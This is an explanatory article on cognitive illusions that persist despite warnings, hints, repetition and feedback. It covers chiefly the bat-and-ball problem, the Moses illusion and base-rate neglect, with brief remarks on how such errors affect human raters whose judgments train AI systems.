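# Cognitive illusions that persist when people are warned and asked again

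## What counts as a cognitive illusion that persists?

A cognitive illusion is a systematic error of judgment in which a wrong answer seems right, much as an optical illusion makes equal lines look unequal. "Systematic" means that people who go wrong tend to go wrong in the same way, which carelessness alone would not produce. Psychologists have studied such errors closely since the early 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to compare people's judgments with the rules of probability. In *Cognitive Illusions*, Pohl (2022) collects research on illusions in thinking, judgment and memory, and asks whether they prove that human information processing is faulty or are only by-products of mechanisms that usually work well.

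Many errors disappear as soon as someone points them out, but people keep making others despite warnings, hints, repetition and rewording, even when they have the knowledge to avoid them.

### Three questions to try

Much of the evidence on persistence comes from three short questions. They work best on a reader who answers all three before going on.

1. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What is the price of the ball?
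2. How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?
3. One person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test for the disease has a false positive rate of 5 percent, so 5 percent of healthy people test positive. Someone tests positive. What is the chance that this person has the disease?

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. A 10-cent ball would need a $1.10 bat, for a total of $1.20. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) made this the first item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems that are easy to get wrong but easy to understand once explained.

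No number is a correct answer to the Moses question, because in the Bible Noah took the animals aboard. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) counts "can't say" as the correct response, but "none" would show just as well that the reader had noticed the wrong name.

The person who tested positive has about a 2 percent chance of having the disease, because among 1,000 people the test flags the one who is sick and about 50 who are healthy. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

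P(disease | positive) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0196

The "1" in the formula is an assumption that the test catches every sick person, which the question doesn't state. If it caught only 80 percent of them, the answer would fall to about 1.6 percent, so the missing detail can't justify an answer of 95 percent. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) traces the problem to Casscells and colleagues, who gave it to physicians. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students gave the right answer in a later survey. Psychologists call the mistake base-rate neglect. The base rate is how common something is in the population before anyone considers evidence about the particular case, here 1 in 1,000.

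Each question has a lure, a wrong answer that comes to mind first: "10 cents", "two" and "95 percent". Each also has a right answer that most adults could reach with what they already know. This is less clear for the disease question, because many people have never learned Bayes' rule and have to think of counting cases for themselves. Someone who has never heard of Noah and answers "two" is not under an illusion, which is why Speckmann and Unkelbach tested separately whether people knew the facts behind their questions.

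### Fast answers and slow answers

The usual account of lures starts from heuristics, mental shortcuts that give an adequate answer with little effort. The sum of $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and Kahneman and Frederick suggested that people who answer "10 cents" have in effect solved an easier problem, in which the bat costs $1.00. According to *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse*, people settle for a "good enough" representation of the Moses question and do not check every word. In the disease question, people may similarly take a 5 percent error rate to mean 95 percent certainty and ignore the prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

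Frederick placed these shortcuts within a wider distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 processes are fast and effortless. Frederick's example is recognizing a math teacher's face. System 2 processes are slow and take concentration, as in working out the square root of 19,163 by hand. (Other writers call them Type 1 and Type 2, and theories of this kind are called dual-process theories.) On this account, System 1 produces "10 cents" and System 2 either catches the error or lets it through. Frederick had some direct evidence that "10 cents" comes first. People who solved the problem had often written 10 cents and crossed it out next to the 5, and nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered "10 cents" also thought the problem was easier. They guessed that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered "5 cents" guessed 62 percent.

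Psychologists dispute how much of this picture is right. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend a version of it, quote critics including Keren and Schul, who think that two-system theories "lack conceptual clarity", and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, who argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules and so need no separate systems. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, finds no solid evidence for the assumption that fast thinking cannot produce certain answers. The leading explanations of how people switch from fast to slow thinking depend on that assumption, so they run into trouble too. Jarrett (2016), in *your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*, reports on research that also casts doubt on the assumption.

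*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a blog post, describes its author's experience with the three problems of Frederick's test. Only the bat and ball problem still causes the author trouble. The other two, which involve ratios and exponential growth, hold no temptation at all because their correct answers come immediately. So "fast" and "slow" are safest used to describe how an answer arrives. They don't settle whether it is correct or imply that the mind has two separate systems.

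### The feeling and the answer

"The illusion persists" can mean that the wrong answer still feels right, or that the person still gives it. The Müller-Lyer illusion shows the difference most clearly. In it, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads that point outward and the other in arrowheads that point inward. Someone who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal but will say that they are equal and act accordingly, so the illusion persists only in the first sense.

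Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, looked for the same thing in reasoning and called it simultaneous contradictory belief. Sloman argued that several experiments suggest people can believe two incompatible answers to a problem at once, and that the best explanation is that each answer comes from a different system. The main example is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman devised. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People are asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller. This is wrong if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

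The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould described his own experience of the conflict in a 1988 essay for The New York Review of Books. He knew which answer was correct, yet "a little homunculus in my head continues to jump up and down", insisting that "she can't just be a bank teller".

Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, doubted that this shows two beliefs at once. By their account, some 30 to 40 percent of people who see "Linda is a bank teller" next to the longer statement take it to mean that Linda is a bank teller and *not* active in the feminist movement. On that reading, the longer statement may well be more probable, and a person who later accepts the experimenter's logic has been persuaded about a different question from the one they first answered. Gigerenzer and Regier concede that one earlier study looked for an effect of ambiguous wording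 in the Linda problem and found none. Still, the "just" in Gould's sentence fits their reading rather well.

Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis*, questions whether people hold the contradictory beliefs simultaneously. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, also gives a viewer two incompatible impressions, but one after the other. Sloman had asked five colleagues whether the Linda problem felt more like the Müller-Lyer lines or the Necker cube, and all five chose the lines. Mugg gives this little weight because five psychologists are hardly naive subjects, and prefers a behavioral test. If people who have accepted the right answer must keep suppressing the wrong one, the effort should leave them with fewer mental resources for their next task, which an experimenter could measure.

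Part of the disagreement is about the word "belief". Sloman uses it broadly enough to cover a feeling that a response is appropriate, even one too weak to act on. Many philosophers would not call Gould's homunculus a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) points to people who have resolved a paradox by rejecting one of its premises, though the premise still seems true to them. If seeming and believing are separate states, Gould had one belief about Linda and a conflicting impression that persisted. The choice between these descriptions matters little for the study of persistent error, as long as nobody mistakes the impression for the person's answer.

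A rater is a person whose judgments developers use to train or evaluate an AI system. A rater who feels the pull of "10 cents" but writes "5 cents" has rated correctly, though the pull may slow the rater down or cause slips when the rater is tired. Developers should worry about wrong ratings, which can occur without any inner conflict. Frederick's respondents who answered "10 cents" and supposed that nearly everyone would solve the problem, for example, don't sound conflicted.

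The three questions probably differ in which kind of persistence they show. With the bat and ball, the wrong answer can still feel right after a person knows the correct one. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* describes knowing the correct answer but being unable to see it, and having to stare at the problem for a minute or so each time. Adding the ball's price to the bat's gives 110 cents and subtracting it gives 100, so the bat must lie halfway, at 105. After enough of this reasoning, the answer eventually became obvious. This is one person's introspection, but it suggests that the feeling can change with work. With the Moses question, "two" seems to have little appeal once a reader has noticed the wrong name, but the reader still tends to miss the wrong name in the next question, so the remedies may differ too.

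### A ladder of tests

Whether an error persists also depends on how someone has tried to remove it. Researchers have tried at least nine methods, and an error that remains after one may disappear after another.

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it shows if the error survives |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the identical question again | The error was not a momentary slip, though the person may just be repeating a remembered answer |
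| New surface content | Keeps the structure and changes the objects, names or numbers | The error does not hang on those particular words or figures |
| New format | Turns percentages into counts, or an open question into multiple choice | The error does not hang on the form of the information or of the reply |
| Warning | Says that errors are common | General caution is not enough to find the error |
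| Hint | Says that the lure is wrong | The person has no other route to an answer, or does not believe the hint |
| Disclosure | States the correct answer | The person rejects or ignores the correct answer |
| Feedback | Marks each answer right or wrong over a series of problems | Learning that one was wrong does not teach one how to be right |
| Payment | Pays for correct answers | Lack of motivation is not the main cause |
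| Explanation | Sets out why the correct answer is correct | The person did not follow the reason, or cannot apply it to the next problem |

The order is only roughly one of increasing strength. Warning, hint and disclosure get stronger in that order, because each reveals more than the one before. Payment reveals nothing and tests motivation instead. Speckmann and Unkelbach considered two explanations for the error in the Moses question. People might answer "two" to be cooperative, because a question normally has an answer, in which case adding a "can't say" option should prevent the error. Or they might not care enough to read closely, in which case payment should prevent it. The illusion persisted after both changes, and payment weakened it only a little, so neither explanation can be the main one.

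Care is also needed when an illusion disappears after a problem is reworded. Frederick compared the bat and ball with a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, the banana costing 13 cents more. The structure is identical (the bagel costs 12 cents), and people do much better. But 37 cents doesn't split as neatly as $1.10 does, so the change of content has probably weakened the lure as well. The result shows that people can handle the structure, but not whether they would resist an equally tempting lure in a problem about fruit. A reader of the blog post changed the problem further, asking for the width of one margin when a centered text 100 columns wide sits on a page 110 columns wide. The answer is again 5, but hardly anyone will be tempted by 10, since a page visibly has two margins.

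A person who has just read "the answer is 5 cents" can copy it without understanding anything, so a correct answer after disclosure proves very little. A new problem of the same kind is a much better test, both after disclosure and after an explanation.

Survival is also usually a matter of degree, and it is usually measured across groups. If 60 percent of one group make an error and 50 percent of another group make it after a warning, the error has mostly survived, but the warning helped some people. Researchers can't tell from these percentages whether a particular person would answer the same way with and without the warning, and would have to ask the same people twice to find out.

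### Why raters come into it

Developers train and evaluate many AI systems on human judgments. Often, raters pick the better of two outputs for the same request, and a separate program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the AI system toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training is an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for what scores highest. Picking the best-rated of many outputs is a simpler optimizer. An optimizer favors a high-scoring output whether raters approved it because it was correct or because it contained a lure. An auditor who suspects lures can run an invariance check, which means showing a rater the same content under several presentations (different wording, order, format or context) and flagging the judgments that change. On the ladder, this check uses repetition and changes of surface or format. An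 auditor could add a warning, but hints, disclosure, feedback and explanations all require someone who already knows the right answer, and there may be no such person for the outputs that most need checking. The check can therefore catch a rater's error only if some change of presentation makes the rater answer differently.

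## Why do people still answer ten cents after warnings and hints?

Researchers have tried nearly all of these warnings and hints on the bat-and-ball problem. Frederick and Andrew Meyer of the Chinese University of Hong Kong did much of this work. In *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), they reported 59 studies with 72,310 participants in total.

The error is puzzling because "10 cents" is easy to check. A dollar and 10 cents add up to $1.10, as they should, but they differ by 90 cents instead of a dollar. Almost everyone can do both calculations, so people who answer "10 cents" either don't do them or do them and draw the wrong conclusion. If they don't check, a reminder should help.

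### From a warning to the answer itself

Meyer and Frederick gave people more help in steps. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) quotes their results at length, and Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) gives the exact wording of the last two questions. Those questions use the amounts $110 and $100, so the right answer is $5 and the tempting wrong answer is $10.

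| What people saw | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that many people get the problem wrong | 3,219 in five studies | From 9 points fewer to 17 points more than without it |
| "HINT: 10 cents is not the answer" | 7,766 in eight studies | 16 to 23 points more than without it |
| A request to consider whether the answer could be $5 | 2,002 in one study | 31 percent |
| "The answer is $5", with an instruction to enter the number 5 | 1,001 in one study | 77 percent |

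The warnings came in four versions. With the simplest, "Be careful! Many people miss this problem", correct answers rose from 13 to 23 percent. In another version, people saw a large yellow warning sign and were told that many go wrong because they don't take the time to check. Time spent on the problem then rose from 22 to 33 seconds among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and from 21 to 37 seconds among members of a second online panel. Correct answers rose from 43 to 52 percent in the second panel but fell from 34 to 25 percent on Mechanical Turk. Sex, Drugs and Economics notes that Meyer and Frederick give no significance tests for the warnings, so the fall may well be chance. Still, both groups spent at least half as long again on the problem without a consistent gain in accuracy.

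Time pressure greatly lowers solution rates, but encouraging people to take longer does little, a result Meyer calls "somewhat disappointing" in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*. Most people who solve the problem seem to need the time, but more time would not help most of those who fail.

The hint helped more, and by about the same amount in two designs. In five of the experiments, only some participants saw the hint, and it raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points. In the other three, everyone answered first, then saw the hint and could revise, which raised accuracy by 16 to 22 points. Many people still failed. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that nearly a majority of online participants stuck to their answer after learning that it was wrong.

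People asked to consider $5 only had to check whether it worked, yet more than two thirds still didn't answer correctly. Some of the gain may have come from being asked to consider any answer, because correct answers also rose, from 13 to 19 percent, when Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider $10 instead. If the baseline was the same for the $5 version, the request itself could account for about a third of its effect.

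### Rushing, mischief and suspicion

The hardest result to believe is that 23 percent didn't enter a 5. Marginal Revolution wondered whether some of them were joking and wished for a version that paid for correct answers, but doubted that this would explain the results. Other critics pointed to Google Consumer Surveys, the service that Meyer and Frederick used for the last two studies in the table. People trying to reach something else on the web have to answer its questions before they can go on, so they have good reason to hurry, and they lose nothing by being wrong.

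Meyer replied that about 80 percent of the wrong entries were "10", so they weren't random keystrokes. By that count, roughly 185 of the 1,001 participants typed "10" and about 45 typed some other wrong answer. Meyer also pointed out that "10" takes more work than "5", because a person can copy the 5 from near the blank but has to look further up, find two three-digit numbers and subtract one from the other to get 10.

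This rules out random typing, but two other possibilities remain. Someone in a hurry may have read the first three lines, typed the number that came to mind and never reached the instruction. A careful reader might find it odd that a question prints its own answer, suspect a trap, ignore the printed number, work the problem out and arrive at 10. Both fell for the lure, but neither saw the right answer, believed it was offered in good faith and rejected it. So 23 percent is an upper limit on how many people did that, and the true figure could be far lower. An experimenter could learn more by printing the instruction above the problem, or by telling people to enter some number that is neither 5 nor 10. The effect of paying people would be harder to interpret. Meyer expected payment to raise the 77 percent, but wouldn't have been totally shocked by a fall, because people with money at stake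 might be quicker to suspect a trap.

The objection is weaker for the warning and hint studies. Students solved the problem with pencil and paper in two of the warning studies. Two of the hint studies also used pencil and paper, and another took place in a laboratory. The yellow warning sign made online participants slower, which would not happen if they were only clicking through. Hurried guessing should also produce a wide range of answers, but in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of Mechanical Turk workers, 43.5 percent answered "5 cents", 53.2 percent "10 cents" and only 3.3 percent anything else.

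Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2023) provide some evidence on suspicion in *When and why people perform mindless math*. They asked how many cubic feet of dirt are in an empty box 3 feet deep, wide and long. Just over half of 102 people answered 27, and about a quarter noticed that an empty box contains no dirt. In another problem, Joey goes to the store to buy a pack of chips, and people read the prices of water, chips and gum before saying how much Joey spends. The 602 participants had picked the three prices themselves from menus, so they had less reason to think the experimenter had planted the numbers. When the prices were round, 53 percent added up all three, compared with 68 percent when the prices were awkward, although the sum was then harder and just as unnecessary.

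One possible explanation is that round prices make the question look too easy, so people suspect a trick and read it again. Lawson and colleagues asked participants about this and concluded that suspicion did not cause the difference. Their study can't show how people react to a question that includes its own answer, which is suspicious for a different reason. But it does count against laziness as a general explanation, because here too the people who answered incorrectly did more arithmetic than those who answered correctly.

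### A check that lets the wrong answer through

Meyer and Frederick's explanation is that people do check "10 cents", but only approximately. The process they describe runs roughly as follows.

1. The numbers invite an easy calculation. Byrd describes an experiment of theirs which suggests that most people reach the lure by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10.
2. The person compares the result with the problem in a rough way. A dollar and 10 cents make $1.10, and the bat costs a lot more than the ball, by something close to a dollar.
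3. Nothing looks wrong, so the person accepts the answer without working out the exact difference.
4. If the rough comparison does turn up something wrong, the person slows down and starts on the problem properly.

The first step differs a little from the usual account, in which "10 cents" simply comes to mind. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, which sorts judgments by the pattern of their errors, also treats the lure as a calculation. If people were estimating by feel, their wrong answers would vary, but nearly all the wrong answers are identical, as they would be if people did the wrong sum correctly. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* likewise uses the distribution of answers to argue that the fast-intuition account is too simple. Byrd reports that Meyer and Frederick themselves point out that people often know how they arrived at "10 cents", which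 is hard to reconcile with the view that an unconscious system produces it.

A little algebra shows why a rough check passes the original problem. Let T be the total price and D the difference that the problem asks for. The ball costs (T − D)/2, and the lure is T − D, exactly twice as much. If the ball did cost T − D, the bat would have to cost D to keep the total right, and the two prices would differ by

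D − (T − D) = 2D − T,

which falls short of D by T − D. With T = $110 and D = $100, the lure gives a difference of $90 where the problem demands $100. That is 10 percent off, and easy to miss. Now suppose the total stays at $110 but the bat costs only $60 more. The lure becomes $50, the bat costs $60, and they differ by $10 where the problem demands $60. If the bat costs $20 more, the lure makes the ball $90 and the bat $20, so the bat is now the cheaper of the two. Even a very rough check should catch that.

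So the account predicts that people will do better as the price difference shrinks, and Meyer and Frederick found that they do. In the passage that Sex, Drugs and Economics quotes, participants slowed down as the difference decreased, and solution rates rose from 14 to 57 percent. No warning or hint produced as large a gain, and these participants were given no advice. Meyer told CUHK Business School that the only way they found to stop people from giving the lure was to change the question so that the easy calculation gave an implausible answer.

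The new numbers, like those in Frederick's banana and bagel problem, also make the wrong answer less tempting, so some people may do better without checking anything. The slower responses fit the checker account, but people would also slow down if no answer came to mind at once. And 43 percent of people still answered incorrectly.

A rough check can't fully explain the error, because some people do the exact check and still get it wrong. In another experiment that Meyer described to CUHK Business School, one group was told that a bat costs $100 and a ball $10. A second group solved the bat and ball problem and gave both prices, and most said $100 and $10. The experimenters then asked everyone whether the two prices differ by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group said yes, but three quarters of those who had come up with these prices themselves did.

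The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the three quarters are a share of people who had already made a mistake and may be worse at arithmetic. But that can't explain much of the gap. More than half of the second group gave those prices, so three quarters of them make up more than 37 percent of the whole group, compared with hardly anyone in the first. A better alternative explanation is that some people didn't calculate and may have just repeated what they had read, that the bat costs $100 more than the ball. Meyer thinks that after a mistake, the logic that would expose it "is often corrupted". Either way, asking people to verify their own answer is a much weaker test than asking them to verify the same answer as a fresh question.

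Lawson and colleagues suggest that checking an answer can make things worse. A person may confirm that the ball costs $10, the bat costs $100 and the total is $110, all of which is consistent, and become more satisfied with the answer than before. Meyer and Frederick mention several related phenomena. One is Sloman's simultaneous contradictory belief, which applies here because nobody really believes that $1.00 and $0.10 differ by $1.00. Another is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from seeing a better one. Lawson and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which this effect kept even expert chess players from finding the better solution.

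### Careless and hopeless

Psychologists commonly use the bat-and-ball problem to sort people into the reflective, who answer 5 cents, and the intuitive, who answer 10. Meyer and Frederick propose splitting the intuitive group by how they respond to the hint that 10 is wrong. The "careless" change their answer to 5, while the "hopeless" remain "unable or unwilling to compute the correct response."

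In the three experiments where people could revise their answers, the increase in correct answers after the hint directly estimates the share of people who were careless, as long as hardly anyone changed from right to wrong. By this estimate, 16 to 22 percent of all participants were careless. The hopeless share depends heavily on who takes part. If 13 percent solve the problem unaided and another 20 percent solve it after the hint, two thirds of the sample is hopeless. If 43 percent solve it unaided, as in the second online panel, the same gain would leave a little over a third hopeless.

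"Unable or unwilling" covers different kinds of people. Some may not believe the hint or may not care to act on it. Others may accept that 10 is wrong but be stuck because they could only think of subtracting.

Weak arithmetic is unlikely to be the main reason people answer ten cents. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, about 100 people answered three problems with a lure and three without. They averaged 2.44 out of 3 correct on the problems without a lure and 1.36 on those with one, although the sums without a lure were presumably harder. One of these asked about a cake and a piece of fruit that cost $8.47 together, with the cake costing $6.71. Because that problem gives the price of the cake, solving it shows that people can subtract, but not that they can turn "costs $1.00 more than" into an equation.

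Meyer and Frederick believe the problem tests more than mathematical ability, partly because of how people respond to the hint. Byrd finds their argument interesting but says it isn't exactly direct evidence. In Byrd's own research with Conway, mathematical tests of reflection were related to moral decisions in the same way as an ordinary math test, but logical tests of reflection were not. Reflection and numeracy may be different things that this problem doesn't separate. Either way, "hopeless" describes how someone responded to one hint on one problem, not what they could learn, since people do better when taught the underlying equation.

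### Fifty versions of the same problem

Perhaps people would learn to solve the problem if they saw it often enough. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 online participants 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in about an hour, each with new objects and numbers. In one, a building had 340 dogs and cats in total and 300 more dogs than cats. Participants chose the number of cats from four answers, 20 (correct), 40 (the lure), 60 and 10. They also answered 50 control problems without a lure ("There are 300 dogs") and ten simple additions to break up the monotony.

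The experiment used the two-response procedure, which separates a first hunch from a considered answer. Before each problem, participants saw four crosses in a grid and had to remember the pattern. They then had five seconds, about the time it takes to read the problem, to pick the first answer that came to them. After reporting the pattern, they saw the same problem again and could think about it for as long as they liked.

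Of the 62 people, 38 were mostly wrong from start to finish, in both their hunches and their considered answers. Another 14 gave a correct considered answer to the first problem and usually kept answering correctly. The remaining 10 gave the lure at first and then caught on, always before the twentieth problem and often sooner.

Boredom doesn't explain the 38. On the control problems, participants chose correctly 96.6 percent of the time under pressure and 99 percent of the time with unlimited time, so they were still reading at the end of the hour. Their errors didn't become more random either. Almost everyone who got the last problem wrong chose the lure, just as on the first. The result is more striking because the problems were multiple choice, so the right answer was on the screen every time and anyone could have tested it.

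Raoelison and De Neys don't think a longer session would have helped, since the participants who caught on did so early. They also mixed standard and control problems, which should draw attention to the words "more than". But they gave no feedback or instruction, and they stress that their result is about what people learn on their own.

The people who did catch on learned quickly. Typically, a participant would give the lure as a hunch, correct it after some thought, and then get the next problem right within five seconds. They may have learned only to halve the first number that came to mind. Even so, they had to apply the rule to new quantities and avoid using it on the control problems, where halving would give a wrong answer.

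Researchers disagree about whether people can solve the bat and ball by intuition. De Neys and others have found that people who answer correctly after deliberation often had the right answer as their first hunch. Meyer and Frederick doubt that most correct answers are intuitive. According to CUHK Business School, Meyer objects that many of the supposedly intuitive solutions came late in a series of similar problems, so people may have been applying a method they had just worked out. The study of 50 versions gives this some support. Only 5 of the 62 participants had the right hunch from the beginning, and nearly everyone else who ended up with correct hunches had first corrected a wrong one. But Byrd reports that when people think aloud while solving such problems, 20 to 80 percent of correct answers come without reflection, with the higher rates on the bat and ball.

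Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, gave people 15 standard and 15 control problems in three blocks, and in the middle block told some of them after each answer whether it was right. On average, this feedback made no significant difference beyond that of repetition alone. According to the poster *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem* (Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys, 2019), the first study had 50 participants, all of whom received feedback, and the second had 80, only some of whom did. Studies of this size could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not a dramatic one.

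People did notice the feedback. They answered more slowly after it, and a few improved consistently. Those few had already hesitated more over the standard problems before any feedback, and they took longer after hearing that they were wrong. For most people, being told they are wrong seems to work much like the hint and leaves them just as stuck.

### Signs of doubt

This hesitation suggests that some people who answer "10 cents" half-notice a problem with their answer. To measure this, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) gave 248 students the bat and ball problem and a matched problem without a lure, in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. After each problem, students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Only 21 percent solved the bat and ball problem, and nearly all the others gave the lure. Those who gave the lure were significantly less confident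 in it than in their answer about the banana. This drop in confidence is called error sensitivity, and the researchers concluded from it that people who take mental shortcuts are not wholly unaware of their errors.

A direct replication also found the drop in confidence. In *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Machalani, Gallant and colleagues tested 264 students at McGill University. Confidence dropped among those who gave the lure, while students who answered correctly were about equally confident on both problems. The size of the effect was also similar. The type of problem accounted for 23 percent of the relevant variation in confidence in the original study and about 22 percent in the replication, as calculated from its test statistic. Half of the McGill students solved the problem, a larger share than in the original study, perhaps because some had met it before.

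Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini (2014), in *Feelings of error in reasoning*, asked about the unease directly. Their questionnaire described an unpleasant sensation of not behaving exactly as one should, and 145 Italian students rated how strongly they had felt it during each problem. On a scale from 0 to 24, students who got the standard problem wrong averaged 16.5, and those who solved it averaged 8.8. In a second study, 148 students had to choose between 5 and 10 cents, and the averages were closer, at 14.2 for those who chose wrongly and 11.3 for those who chose correctly. Seeing both answers seems to have made the people who were right more uneasy and some of those who were wrong less so. Describing the feeling first may have encouraged students to report it, but that can't explain the difference between the standard and control problems, since the same students reported very little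 unease (about 2 points or less) after the control problem.

The control problem is a bigger worry in all these studies. It has no lure, but it is also much easier, so lower confidence on the bat-and-ball problem might only mean that people found it harder. In *Exploring the determinants of confidence in the bat-and-ball problem*, Szollosi, Bago and colleagues (2017) found that people's confidence was predicted by how difficult they thought the problem was and whether they had tried to verify their answer. On this reading, someone who says "10 cents" with slightly less confidence may know that they didn't check, but not suspect that the answer is wrong. This would also explain why people who solve the problem stay confident, since they are more likely to have checked. Machalani and colleagues also question whether confidence ratings measure sensitivity to the error at all.

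*Second-guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) provides the best evidence that people sense something more specific. After people answered, the experimenters let them guess again. Across three studies that asked in different ways, people who had said "10 cents" mostly guessed a smaller amount. General unease about a hard problem would not tell them whether their answer was too high or too low. However, being invited to guess again suggests that the first answer was wrong, so they may have realized only then that it was too high. But if they know the answer is below 10 cents and still can't name it, that would help explain why so many of them still get it wrong after the hint.

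Researchers disagree about how strong the doubt is. Raoelison and De Neys accept that it exists, but cite four studies in which some people who gave the lure showed no sign of it. *Metareasoning*, a 2025 overview, describes two studies in which people who answered incorrectly were more overconfident when the problem had a lure, because they generally didn't realize that another answer was available. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) argue that people who solve the problem, by contrast, have usually thought of "10 cents" before reaching "5 cents", so they know both answers and can be confident that they avoided the lure.

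Meyer and Frederick offered Yale undergraduates a choice between $1 for certain and $2 if their answer was correct. Of the 22 who had given the lure, 16 preferred to bet on it. For someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk, that choice makes sense only if they think their answer is more likely right than wrong.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Error sensitivity is measured by comparing a person's confidence on two problems, and overconfidence by comparing confidence with accuracy. Someone who is 95 percent sure of their answer to the banana problem and 80 percent sure that the ball costs 10 cents is both sensitive to the error and badly overconfident, and would take the bet. Many people do seem to doubt their answer, but usually not enough to change it.

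Researchers also disagree about where the doubt comes from. De Neys attributes it to people automatically producing the logical answer alongside the tempting one and feeling the conflict between them. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, a 2025 paper on logic problems, calls this claim controversial. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, from the same year, supports it for another kind of problem. In its experiment, 45 people gave rapid answers to problems with extreme base rates, and their confidence averaged 5.27 when the base rate conflicted with a stereotype and 5.54 when it did not. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and the averages cover all answers, including those that took the base rate into account.

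The doubt may also wear off. Raoelison and De Neys measured how much longer people took to give a wrong answer to a standard problem than a right answer to a control problem. Between the first trial and the last, this extra hesitation fell from 689 milliseconds to 358 for considered answers, and from 316 to slightly below zero for hunches. Individual times varied so widely that this is only a trend, but it runs against the hope that practice makes people more alert to the conflict.

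## Why do people accept premises they know to be false?

Most people who try the question about Moses and the animals reply "two", even when they know that it was Noah who built the Ark. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, calls this a semantic illusion, in which someone reads a wrong but related word as if it were the right one, despite knowing the relevant fact. Researchers call a question with the wrong word "distorted". They usually check that people know the fact by asking a direct question, such as "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"

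### The first experiments

Erickson and Mattson (1981) introduced the illusion in *From Words to Meaning*. They warned people that some questions might have something wrong with them, and gave an example. On average, people who had the relevant knowledge still answered 52.3 percent of the four distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, modeled their instructions on Erickson and Mattson's and used the example "Why was President Gerald Ford forced to resign his office?", which has no answer because nobody forced Ford to resign.

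Popular accounts often give a figure of 80 percent instead. The psychologist Lisa Fazio reports in The Conversation that 80 percent of participants in the original study missed the error, although they later correctly answered "Who was it that took the animals on the Ark?" So the 80 percent refers to the Moses question alone. If the average over all four questions was 52.3 percent, the other three must have averaged about 43 percent. The Moses question has an unusually high error rate, and later experiments with dozens of questions have mostly found rates between a quarter and a little over half.

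In their second experiment, Erickson and Mattson moved the false name to the front of the sentence, where readers should pay more attention to it. People read "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" and marked it true or false. Errors fell to 26.5 percent, but some of the drop probably came from the switch from answering a question to judging a statement, rather than from the name's new position. Büttner compared the two tasks directly and found that questions produce more errors than statements about the same facts.

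The third experiment varied the false name. The illusion vanished when "Nixon" replaced "Moses", so people do pay some attention to the name. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3 percent as the error rate for the remaining names, but that figure comes from the first experiment. Büttner lists much lower rates for the third: 35.8 percent for the basic version, 33.2 percent for names related in meaning and 13.5 percent for names related in sound.

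### Matching that is good enough

The leading explanation is partial matching, which Lynne Reder and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) starts from the fact that memory has to tolerate imperfect matches. People recognize a friend who looks different from last time, and they answer questions worded differently from how they learned the fact.

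1. The reader takes in the whole question, including the word "Moses".
2. The animals and the Ark bring the biblical story to mind.
3. The reader compares the question with the remembered story and accepts each term that overlaps with it enough. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands that had to do with water.
4. If the overlap passes a threshold, the reader gives the answer stored with the story, "two". If it falls short, as with Nixon, the reader looks more closely and finds the wrong name.

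The threshold isn't fixed. It depends on the situation, and a reader can be stricter or more lenient.

*Locus of the Moses Illusion* (Reder and Kusbit, 1991) tested this account against three others. People might notice the wrong name and politely answer the question the speaker must have meant. They might skip over the name while reading. Or they might recall too little of the story to see that the name doesn't belong in it.

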